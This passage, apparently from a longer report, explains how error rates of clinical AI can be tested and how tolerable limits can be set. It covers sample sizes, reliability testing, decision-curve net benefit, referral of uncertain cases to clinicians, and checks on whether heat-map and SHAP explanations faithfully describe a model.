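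For rare conditions, the number of patients needed becomes very large. In *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study*, Vardanega, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026) planned a test of a non-AI prenatal blood screen for sickle cell disease. They expected its sensitivity to be 99.5% and needed 2,582 affected fetuses to show that it was at least 99%. Since about 4% of the pregnancies in question are affected, the study would need 65,509 pregnancies, which they considered unfeasible if researchers had to recruit and follow them all.

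Companies usually test AI devices on far fewer people. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the public summaries of 691 devices. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300. If a device made no errors on 300 patients, the test would show that its overall error rate was below 1%. If 30 of those patients were ill, the test would show only that the device missed fewer than about 10% of ill patients.

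Claims about subgroups need their own samples for the same reason. Suppose that 20 of the 200 ill patients above were over 80, and that the model missed four of them. The observed miss rate in this group is 20%, twice the overall rate, but the interval runs from 8% to 42%. The true rate may be no higher than the overall rate, or it may be four times as high. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 246 ill patients over 80. If they remained a tenth of all ill patients, the whole test would need about 2,460 ill patients, which means about 24,600 people at a disease prevalence of 10%. Recruiting extra patients over 80 would be much cheaper than enlarging the whole test.

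Few developers publish enough to support such claims. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of radiology products and found 77 that gave both the number of patients in a demographic subgroup and the results for it. Even a published comparison that finds no difference may be weak evidence that the groups fare alike. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit gives the same result when two groups fare alike as when one is too small to reveal a difference. The ability to detect a difference in sensitivity depends on the number of ill patients in the smaller group.

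### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of safety-critical software faced an extreme version of this problem decades ago. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion 10-hour flights. A tester who ran one copy and checked only the outputs would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

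In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a starting belief with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of failing within the next 1,000.

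A developer's good record gives only limited assurance that its next product will meet the required failure rate. By their formula, if all n of a developer's earlier products met the requirement, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 6/7, or about 86%. This weakens one of Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence for reliability, the history of successes and failures, at least where the required failure rate is very low.

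Most clinical AI does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Testing on a few hundred patients with fractures is enough to measure a miss rate of around 7%, like BoneView's. Where people already make many mistakes, a modestly reliable system may also be an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might still reduce the risk that patients faced at the time.

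Butler and Finelli also described an exception to their argument for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, a million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. Many image readers and risk scores qualify because they can process thousands of stored cases overnight. But someone has to establish the right answer for every case, which is usually the slow part. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that this left doubt about whether the answers used to check the results could be trusted. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

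The argument applies to rare, grave errors in systems that people use very often. Showing that a language model recommends a fatal dose in fewer than one in 100,000 answers would take about 300,000 answers without such an error. A pharmacist who spent one minute checking each answer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Even with an error rate below one in 100,000, a service that answered a million questions a month could produce up to ten fatal recommendations a month.

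It also applies, less severely, to software that controls treatment continuously. A pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes about 105,000 adjustments a year for each patient. To show that the pump seriously harms fewer than one patient in 1,000 per year, a company would need about 3,000 patient-years without serious harm. Collecting that much data is difficult before a product goes on sale but realistic once thousands of people use it. For harms this rare, much of the evidence will have to come from monitoring products after they go on sale.

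### What the interval leaves out

All these calculations assume that the answer key is right, that the test cases are independent and resemble future patients, and that the model stays the same. Adding cases narrows the interval but does not make any of these assumptions more accurate.

Errors in the reference standard can make a good model look bad. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated tests in which the reference standard comes from a language model that reads radiology reports and labels each patient as ill or healthy. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, and the labels identify all of them but also wrongly mark 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. The reference standard then contains 1,900 "ill" patients. A perfect diagnostic model flags only the 1,000 who really are ill, so its apparent sensitivity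 is 1,000/1,900, or 53%.

A test can understate a model's error rate if the model and the answer key share the same mistakes. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, explain that a model trained on labels that overlook disease will learn to overlook it too, and will then be scored as correct on test labels from the same source. They asked one radiologist and two trainees to regrade 50 knee X-rays from a public collection that researchers use to train and test models for arthritis. The panel judged 23 of the images indeterminate. Of the 25 that the collection listed as normal, the panel judged only six clearly normal. The panel's grades are also uncertain, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images.

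The same bias arises when one language model grades another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on general multiple-choice questions. A model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A developer who uses a language model to grade medical advice should therefore have clinicians check a sample of the grades.

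Three hundred X-rays from 30 patients also provide less evidence than 300 X-rays from different patients, because a model that misreads one image of an unusual knee will probably misread the others. Cases that researchers choose because the diagnosis is clear will be easier than those in a clinic. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test inputs must be statistically representative of real use, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. Differences between the test cases and a hospital's patients therefore add uncertainty that the interval does not include. A hospital can measure performance again on its own patients, but it would need the sample sizes above and may see only a few dozen cases of a disease in a year.

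Updates raise a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable this could make the system. Strictly, the count of error-free cases used in the rule of three must then restart from zero. Developers can quickly run the new version on stored cases, which will catch many new faults. But if they keep adjusting the model until it passes those cases, the results gradually stop being evidence of how it will perform on new patients.

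The interval also does not measure how errors cluster. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes earlier theory in which a model's errors become perfectly correlated when institutions share it. If one hospital's software misreads a patient's scan, any other hospital that runs the same software on that scan will misread it in the same way. Two independent readers who each miss 10% of cancers would both miss the same cancer only 1% of the time, while two copies of a model with that miss rate would both miss it 10% of the time.

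Using two different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose one cancer in ten is hard to see, and each of two models misses 55% of the hard cancers and 5% of the others. Each model misses 10% of cancers overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both models miss 3.25% of cancers, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were fully independent. Language models appear to share errors in this way. On one of the public leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so this overlap may have grown as models have improved, though the 60% figure may not hold for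 clinical questions.

Sharing one model is sometimes reasonable. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper, disputes the claim that using a single algorithm makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. It accepts that using several algorithms gives more information if the single algorithm is no better than the alternatives. A hospital would therefore need a strong reason to buy a clearly worse model for the sake of variety. But a low average error rate cannot show whether failures will happen one at a time or at hundreds of hospitals in the same week, because that depends on how many sites share the software and how quickly someone can withdraw it.

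### The average and the patient in the room

Even a precise and unbiased error rate describes a group of patients, and every patient belongs to many groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Its sensitivity was 47% overall, 48% for men and 46% for women, so a comparison by sex would have suggested that the model worked about equally well for everyone. They then used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups, based on the model's predictions and on visual features extracted by a separate model. Sensitivity across these groups ranged from 10% to 98%.

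Part of that range follows from the method. A group made up of images that the model scores as positive is guaranteed a high sensitivity, and the group with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of only 2%. But the groups also differed in how well the model ranked diseased hearts above healthy ones, which sorting by score does not explain as easily. Many groups matched recognisable features, such as the angle of the X-ray or the presence of tubes and pacemakers, but others had no known explanation. Sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between two groups with similar descriptions.

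Error rates by subgroup are more useful to a clinician than one overall rate if the subgroups reflect what makes the model fail. Narrower subgroups resemble the individual patient more closely, but they leave fewer cases from which to estimate each rate. An 84-year-old man with a pacemaker, a curved spine and an X-ray taken in bed may have no close match in the test set. Some errors also do more harm than others. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) note in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* that a system of acceptable average quality can still be dangerous if its worst errors fall on high-risk cases.

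Calibration narrows the gap in a different way, because each patient gets a probability rather than one overall error rate. But to confirm a breast cancer risk of 3% to within one percentage point, researchers would have to follow about 1,100 women with scores close to 3%. They would also have to check each range of scores separately, since Roy and colleagues warn that an average across ranges can hide one where the model is badly wrong.

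Two calibrated models can give the same patient different risks, so a calibrated score is not the patient's one true risk. Imagine 1,000 people to whom one model gives a 20% risk, of whom 200 fall ill. A second model, using other information, gives half of them 5% and the other half 35%. If 25 people in the first half and 175 in the second fall ill, both models are perfectly calibrated, but they disagree about every person's risk. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, even equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same individuals. A doctor can still use the score as one good estimate among several possible ones, especially when other facts about the patient point clearly to a higher or lower risk.

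### What knowing the reasoning could add

More test cases improve the estimate of how often a model fails on patients like those already tested. Understanding how the model reasons could also help predict how it will perform on patients unlike any in the tests. If engineers can see that a dosing program checks every dose against a fixed maximum before releasing it, they have good grounds to expect no dose above that maximum, even for combinations of age, weight and kidney function that were never tested. Showing the same by testing alone could take hundreds of thousands of cases.

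Littlewood and Strigini make this point more generally in a Bayesian analysis. In one example, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but there is time to test it for only a thousand. Testing can then give an observer the required confidence only if they more or less believed beforehand that the system would meet the requirement. They add that such a belief must have a scientific foundation. Understanding how the system works could provide one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) likewise recommends using all available information when a test has produced no failures, instead of relying on a deliberately cautious default.

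Knowing a model's reasoning could also show where to test it. X-rays taken from front to back, as is common for patients who cannot stand, make the heart look larger than it is. A radiologist who knew that a model relied mainly on the heart's width would expect false alarms on these images and could ask for a separate test of them. This knowledge could also help with individual patients, since a flag based on the heart's apparent width in such an image would deserve less weight than the average flag.

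All of this depends on the account of the reasoning being true. Roy and colleagues tested a diagnostic tool meant to identify why a risk model treated groups differently, using synthetic data where they knew the cause. The tool was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of variables to examine, it found the cause in none of the 48 cases and gave no warning that anything was wrong.

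## How a tolerable error rate can be set

Testing can put an upper bound on an error rate, but someone still has to decide what bound is acceptable. A single percentage is a poor way to set that bound because it counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the model missed 10 ill patients and raised 90 false alarms. Suppose that clinicians who see the same patients have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so they miss 20 ill patients and raise 45 false alarms. The clinicians make fewer errors in total, 65 against the model's 100, but the model finds 10 more of the ill patients. A rule that declared all 1,000 patients healthy without examining them would also make 100 errors, all of them missed cases.

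### The cost of each kind of error

Decision theory offers a way to weigh the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. The cost of a miss, C_FN, is how much worse off an ill patient is without treatment than with it. The cost of a false alarm, C_FP, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. "Treatment" here can mean any action, including a scan or a biopsy. The expected costs are:

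- if the clinician acts: (1 − p) × C_FP
- if the clinician does not act: p × C_FN

Acting is better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating an ill patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two versions are the same because B is the benefit lost when an ill patient is missed.

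Few people could say offhand how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. They could more easily say how high their risk of cancer would have to be before they wanted a biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

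The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a stroke or a serious bleed. If these harms are as bad as a heart attack, a patient with a 10% risk breaks even, because the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the break-even point would be 5%. A hospital would therefore need to change the threshold when a better drug arrived, even if the model stayed the same. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for the patient's own values. For the first drug, a patient who considers its harms twice as bad as a heart attack has a threshold of 20% instead of 10%.

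Sometimes a miss does little harm because finding the disease earlier does not help. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, cites a trial in which doctors started chemotherapy earlier after detecting a rise in CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. Overall survival did not improve. A model that was better at detecting that rise would make fewer errors but might not help patients.

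Doctors who agree about the medical facts can still choose very different thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced operation and a more conservative one. A common recommendation is to choose the advanced operation when the estimated probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Researchers consulted clinicians from several countries, whose thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts up to 1.5.

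### Net benefit

Once a threshold is chosen, decision curve analysis combines both kinds of error into one figure, called net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of ill patients flagged, FP is the number of false alarms, n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one detected case. The model in the example scores 0.090 − 0.090/9 = 0.080, and the clinicians score 0.080 − 0.045/9 = 0.075. A score of 0.080 is equivalent to finding 80 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms, so the model's advantage of 0.005 over the clinicians is equivalent to five extra detected cases per 1,000.

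| A miss is as bad as | Threshold | Model | Clinicians | Treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 false alarms | 5% | 0.085 | 0.078 | 0.053 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 4.5 false alarms | about 18% | 0.070 | 0.070 | −0.100 |
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 0 | 0.035 | −0.800 |

The ranking changes at a threshold of about 18%. The model finds 10 more ill patients than the clinicians but raises 45 more false alarms, or 4.5 for each extra case. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than 4.5 false alarms, and the clinicians are better for anyone who thinks a miss is less bad than that. The thresholds that clinicians gave for ADNEX fall on both sides of 18%. Those were for a different disease, but they suggest that two hospitals could reasonably make opposite choices from the same test results.

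Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero, so at equal weights using the model is no better than treating nobody. Treating everyone is another useful comparison because it also requires no model. *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality* compared models that predicted death within a year of a heart attack. At a 15% threshold, a purpose-built neural network had a net benefit 13.2 per 1,000 patients higher than treating everyone. Two general language models, Qwen-2 and Llama-3, beat treating everyone by less than one per 1,000. Both are now old, but a newer model could do as poorly in the same comparison, and reporting only its accuracy would not reveal this.

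The table keeps the model's cutoff fixed, which somewhat understates the model's usefulness. A hospital that considered the two errors equally bad could raise the cutoff to get fewer false alarms. Decision curve analysis normally recalculates sensitivity and specificity at each threshold to allow for this, but the method then depends on calibration. As Vickers and colleagues point out, dividing all of a model's risks by 10 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that it was 4% and probably decline a biopsy.

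Vickers and colleagues also argue that people should choose the option with the higher expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. For example, a commuter should take a bus route that has averaged 30 minutes over one that has averaged 35. This advice is good when the options are otherwise equal. But a hospital that replaces an existing service takes on costs and risks that are hard to reverse, so it has reason to want stronger evidence than a lead of 0.005 in a sample with 100 ill patients.

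Staff time also limits the choice of threshold. If a palliative care team can see only 20 new patients a week, a threshold that produces 60 alerts is unworkable, however well it reflects the consequences of each error. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* therefore chose thresholds for palliative care according to how many alerts staff could handle, and valued the outcomes separately. When visits are limited, a false alarm inconveniences one patient and may also take a visit from another who needed it.

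### Four yardsticks

Net benefit helps compare options, but a regulator or hospital also needs a standard that the system must meet. The four main candidates each allow different errors.

A fixed performance goal, such as 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is the simplest option. Developers know the target in advance, and nobody has to test clinicians on the same cases. But the same goal can be sensible in one population and harmful in another. Where 10% of patients are ill, the model in the example meets the goal and has a net benefit of 0.080 at the 10% threshold. Where 1% are ill, it raises 11 false alarms for each case it detects, and its net benefit falls to −0.002, which is worse than not using it. Van Calster and colleagues object similarly to demanding "at least 90% sensitivity". They find no basis for that goal in decision analysis, because it can require very different decision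 thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. Whoever sets a fixed goal, usually a regulator or a developer with a regulator's agreement, should therefore state the population and the relative harms of missed cases and false alarms that it assumes.

The second yardstick requires a system to be no worse than clinicians by more than a stated margin. If clinicians find 80% of cases and the margin is five percentage points, a system that finds 75% is acceptable. Among 10,000 ill patients, that system would miss 500 more than clinicians would. This can be reasonable if the system makes care faster or reaches more people, but the margin should reflect what patients gain. Trial designers have an incentive to choose a wide margin, because a narrow one requires many more patients. Margins can also add up across products, since a second product that only has to be within five points of the first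 may find as few as 70% of cases.

Designers also have to decide which measure the margin applies to. The model in the example has higher sensitivity than the clinicians, but its specificity is five points lower. It would fail a test that required it to be within three points of the clinicians on both measures, even though its net benefit is higher at the 10% threshold. Setting the margin on net benefit would avoid this problem, but people would first have to agree on how to weigh missed cases against false positives.

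Requiring software to match the best clinician is a more demanding standard, with obvious appeal for patients. It makes most sense where the software would replace an expert whom patients can see. Elsewhere it may exclude a system that is better than the doctor most patients get. The highest score in a group of clinicians also partly reflects luck. If ten clinicians all have a true sensitivity of 80%, and each reads 100 ill cases, the highest score will typically be about 86%. A fair test would identify the best clinician on one set of cases and measure that person's performance on another. The designers would also have to define "best", since the clinician who misses the fewest cases may raise the most false alarms.

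The fourth yardstick is whether the system improves on the care patients get now. Where no specialist is available, a system that misses 25% of cases could be acceptable by this standard, because without it patients might go undiagnosed. Doing nothing also has an error rate. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes a test on 100 clinical cases in which a baseline that never recommended any action made 29 severely harmful errors.

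This yardstick requires an accurate account of existing care. A system that helps clinicians should be judged by comparing clinicians who use it with clinicians who don't, since it gets no credit for cases they would have caught anyway. The palliative care study likewise accounts for the expected value of routine care when it estimates what a model adds. A low baseline can also become an excuse for not improving care. A health authority that accepts a 25% miss rate because a district has no specialists should set a date for reviewing the decision and check that the software is not delaying their recruitment.

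For most clinical systems, the fourth yardstick seems the best starting point because it is based on what will happen to the patients concerned. A fixed minimum can then prevent a very poor system from being accepted just because it beats very poor care. Developers can supply the performance figures, but the people affected by the errors should have a say in how much weight each kind of error gets. Clinicians see the harm from missed cases and unnecessary treatment, patients live with it, and whoever runs the service has to staff the follow-up appointments.

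Whatever standard is used, the limit has to be more specific than "95% accurate". *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends that an action threshold specify what happens above and below it, how many false positives and false negatives are acceptable, how often to repeat the test, and whether the action is reversible. Kelly (2026) proposes treating such commitments as a contract that gives users explicit promises about a system's reliability, scope, equity, and handling of shifts and uncertainty.

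### Passing uncertain cases to people

A limit on the overall error rate allows a model to do badly on difficult cases if it does well on easy ones. Another approach is abstention, in which the model passes a case to a person when its confidence is low. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients, and 70 of those errors are among the 300 patients for whom its confidence is lowest. If it abstains on those 300, its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 10% to 4.3% (30/700).

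That figure leaves out the patients who went to clinicians. At five minutes each, 300 reviews take 25 hours. The clinicians' overall error rate is 6.5%, but they will probably do worse on these harder cases. If they get 15% wrong, they make 45 errors, which brings the total to 75. The combined system makes fewer errors than the model alone, but 10 more than clinicians would make if they read every case. It saves the clinicians about 58 hours. Whether the time saved justifies the extra errors depends again on how many of the errors are misses.

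The earlier cost calculation can also show when to refer a case for human review. Let C_R be the cost of a review, including the reviewer's time and the errors the reviewer is likely to make. The system should clear a patient if p × C_FN is below C_R, act if (1 − p) × C_FP is below C_R, and otherwise refer the case. If a false alarm costs 1, a miss 9 and a review 0.3, the system clears patients whose risk is below 3.3%, acts on those above 70%, and refers everyone in between. If staff shortages double the cost of a review, those limits move to 6.7% and 40%. If a review costs 0.9 or more, it is never worthwhile.

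Medicine has used this three-way division for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for doctors who can order another test. They should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat above the upper one.

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee instead of a cost-based rule. It outputs a list of possible diagnoses that contains the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. One common version works as follows:

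1. Take 199 past patients whose diagnoses are known and who played no part in training the model.
2. For each one, note the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 190th as a cutoff.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives at least that probability.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 199, the list has at least a 95% chance of containing the true diagnosis. This holds for any model, however opaque or badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists. The clinician can act on a list with one diagnosis and investigate further when there are several.

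The guarantee holds only on average over all patients. If 10% of patients are ill, lists that are right for every healthy patient but only half of the ill ones would still be right 95% of the time. Engineers can prevent this by calculating separate cutoffs for ill and healthy patients, which requires enough past cases of each. The error rate can also be higher among the cases a hospital would act on. Suppose the only options are "ill" and "healthy", and half of the lists contain both. Those lists can't be wrong, so if 5% of all lists are wrong, the errors all fall in the other half, where the error rate is 10%.

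*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SA-ROC that starts from the reliability clinicians want. Clinicians set a minimum positive predictive value for ruling disease in and a minimum negative predictive value for ruling it out. The software then searches past cases for the lowest score above which flags meet the first target, and the highest score below which clearances meet the second. It can act alone on patients who score above the first threshold or below the second. Patients in the "Gray Zone" between them go to a human expert.

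They tried the method on two FDA-cleared products that read mammograms, using 1,000 past examinations, of which 400 showed cancer. The first product scored better, at 0.928 against 0.882, on the usual summary measure of how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. But when the researchers allowed no missed cancers among the cleared women, the first product could clear only 16.7% of examinations and the second could clear 29.0%. The first product left less work for people only when the targets were below 95%. The better choice therefore depends on the limit, and a hospital that chose by overall score might have given its radiologists more to read.

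Even with the second product, people would have to handle most of the examinations, and a stricter policy would leave them more. When Kim and colleagues gave missed cancers an overwhelming penalty, the best policy for the first product was to clear nobody, act alone only on the most certain positives, and send everything else to people. A hospital that says no missed cancer is ever acceptable should expect this result.

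A target of "100%" also describes only past cases. None of the 400 cancers scored below the second product's cutoff, so by the rule of three, up to about 0.75% of future cancers could score below it. Suppose a service screens 100,000 women, 500 of whom have cancer. If they resemble the women in the study, the software would clear about 48,000 and miss at most about four cancers. That might be an excellent result, but a target of "100%" doesn't guarantee that no cancers will be missed. Kim and colleagues warn that cutoffs for such strict targets are unstable because they depend on a few extreme scores.

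Predictive values can also be misleading targets when a disease is rare. In the same service, clearing all 100,000 women without looking at their scans would be right 99.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues offer a rule-out target of 99% as an example of near-perfect confidence for screening, but software could meet that target here by clearing everyone. Their test set avoided this problem because 40% of the examinations showed cancer. They acknowledge that the zones change with prevalence and need local testing. For ordinary screening, a limit on the share of cancers missed would be a safer target.

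The people who take the remaining cases are not an independent safeguard either, since Kim and colleagues found that radiologists also struggled with Gray Zone cases. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) compared predictions with mammography data and found that treating AI and radiologist scores as unrelated led to inaccurate estimates of their combined performance. It also found that letting AI handle the clearest cases can produce large gains when the AI is much better than the radiologist, even if no combination beats the AI alone. In that situation, sending cases to people adds work and may add errors, so a hospital should test the combined system before assuming that human review makes it safer.

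### Limits that depend on the user and the site

The same model may also need different limits for different users. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, simulated nurses who follow an AI's advice some of the time. In the main version, a mistake happens only when the AI is wrong and the nurse follows it:

Error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

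Tajima assumed that nurses rely on AI more when tasks are complex and less as they gain experience. Keeping errors under 10% then required the AI to be right at least 89.4% of the time for novices on complex tasks, but only 80.6% for nurses with ten years' experience on simple tasks. At those accuracies, the novices would follow the advice about 94% of the time and the experienced nurses about 51%, so the experienced nurses could tolerate an AI that is wrong nearly twice as often.

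Tajima describes these figures as illustrations, and no hospital should adopt them as standards. The data on reliance came from three experiments in which online workers used a model to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima based the effects of experience and complexity on theory. The formula also assumes that nurses never make a mistake when they reject the AI's advice.

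A second version of the simulation drops that last assumption. If experienced nurses are right 80% of the time when they decide for themselves, their error rate on simple tasks cannot fall below 8.6%, even with a perfect AI, because they still overrule it. If they are right 70% of the time or less, no level of AI accuracy can bring errors under 10%. The exact numbers depend on Tajima's assumptions, but whenever people can reject an AI's advice, limiting the AI's error rate does not limit the error rate of the care it supports.

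Differences between sites can matter as much as differences between users. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, studied a mathematical correction to software that searches patient records. The correction moved relevant documents up the search results in some installations and down in others. Applying it everywhere is worthwhile only if the share of installations that benefit is greater than:

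harm / (benefit + harm)

This rule has the same form as the rule for treating a patient, but it applies to installations. Of 13 configurations, six improved and seven got worse. The average improvement and the average deterioration were almost equal, which put the threshold at 0.50. This assumes that an improvement in search results does as much good as an equal deterioration does harm. The threshold rises to 0.80 if the harm matters four times as much as the benefit, and falls to 0.20 if the benefit matters four times as much as the harm.

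It was harder to find out which installations would benefit from the correction. Mikkelsen reviewed 55 published systems, and none had been tested with it. The effect could not be predicted from the model alone, because one model improved on short extracts from notes but got worse on whole notes. Each site therefore had to test the correction on its own records, and small tests could be misleading. When the correction was harmful, the test wrongly approved it in about two-thirds of trials with 10 documents and in fewer than 3% with 75.

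Mikkelsen's study concerns one adjustment to a search tool, and it measured the position of documents in a list, not a diagnosis or a patient's health. The 13 configurations were not a random sample, and 75 documents may be too few in other settings. Still, the study gives a case in which the formula for the limit was easy to derive, but no one could tell from published information whether a particular site met it.

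## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians catch mistakes

Even a model that stays within a set error rate makes some errors, and hospitals usually rely on clinicians to catch them. Besides the philosophical reasons for wanting explanations, there is a practical one, which is that a clinician who can see why a model gave an output might notice when it is wrong. Explanations can help in this way only if they describe the model accurately and clinicians can use them to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

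### How post hoc explanations work

Many heat maps over medical images come from a method called Grad-CAM. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, cite a survey that found it to be one of the two most common explanation methods in that specialty. An image-reading network contains many filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern. A late layer of the network records how strongly each filter responded in each cell of a coarse grid over the image, and Grad-CAM turns those records into a map:

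1. Choose the output to explain, such as the score for pneumonia.
2. For each filter k, calculate how much the score would rise if the filter's response rose slightly, and average the result over the grid. This average is the filter's weight, wₖ.
3. In each cell, multiply each filter's response, Aₖ, by its weight and add up the products to get Σ wₖAₖ.
4. Set negative totals to zero, stretch the grid over the image and give the highest totals the brightest colours.

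The map is brightest where the filters that raised the score responded most strongly. Because of step 4, it leaves out evidence against the diagnosis. The map is also coarse. If the grid has 7 × 7 cells and the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, which can be larger than a small nodule.

Models that use a patient's record often come with attribution scores, which divide the model's output among its inputs. Most methods do this by comparing the patient with a reference. Suppose a simple model adds 2 points for each degree of temperature and 1 point for every 10 beats per minute of pulse, and a patient has a temperature of 39°C and a pulse of 110. Compared with a healthy person at 37°C and 80, temperature contributes 4 points and pulse 3. Compared with a typical patient on the same ward, at 38.5°C and 90, temperature contributes 1 point and pulse 2. Changing the reference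 changes which factor looks more important, even though the patient and the model are the same.

Explanations can also mislead when inputs act together. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk to patients with fever alone, low blood pressure alone or neither, but 30% to patients with both. SHAP, a popular method for explaining predictions, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the effect of each. For a patient with both fever and low blood pressure, whichever is added second gets the whole 20-point increase, so each averages 10 points. A doctor who reads that fever contributed 10 points might expect a risk of 20% without it, but the model would give 10%.

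In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) used DeepLift to explain a neural network that detects brief disruptions in sleep recordings. DeepLift calculates attributions by comparing the activity of each unit in the network with its activity for a reference input. To keep the display simple, they showed only the ten most important signals for each event, and only attributions that counted in favour of it. A clinician deciding whether to reject an event would probably also have wanted to see what counted against it.

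### Testing an explanation against the model

A heat map can look sensible and still misrepresent which parts of an image influenced the model. Researchers can test this by blurring the brightest area and running the image again. If that area mattered, the model's score should fall further than when they blur an area of the same size elsewhere. The result can be hard to interpret, because a model that wasn't trained on blurred images may score any of them oddly.

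Researchers can also replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and redraw the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect what the model learned and may just show edges in the image. The most direct test uses a model with a known fault. Engineers might train a model on X-rays in which every sick patient's image carries a small marker, confirm that the model relies on the marker, and then check whether the map highlights it.

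The equivalent test for attribution scores is to change one input and compare the change in predicted risk with that input's score. In the example above, removing the fever would lower the predicted risk by 20 points, twice the fever's attribution. The attribution is correct by SHAP's rules, but most doctors would want to know how much the predicted risk would fall without the fever, and the attribution doesn't measure that.

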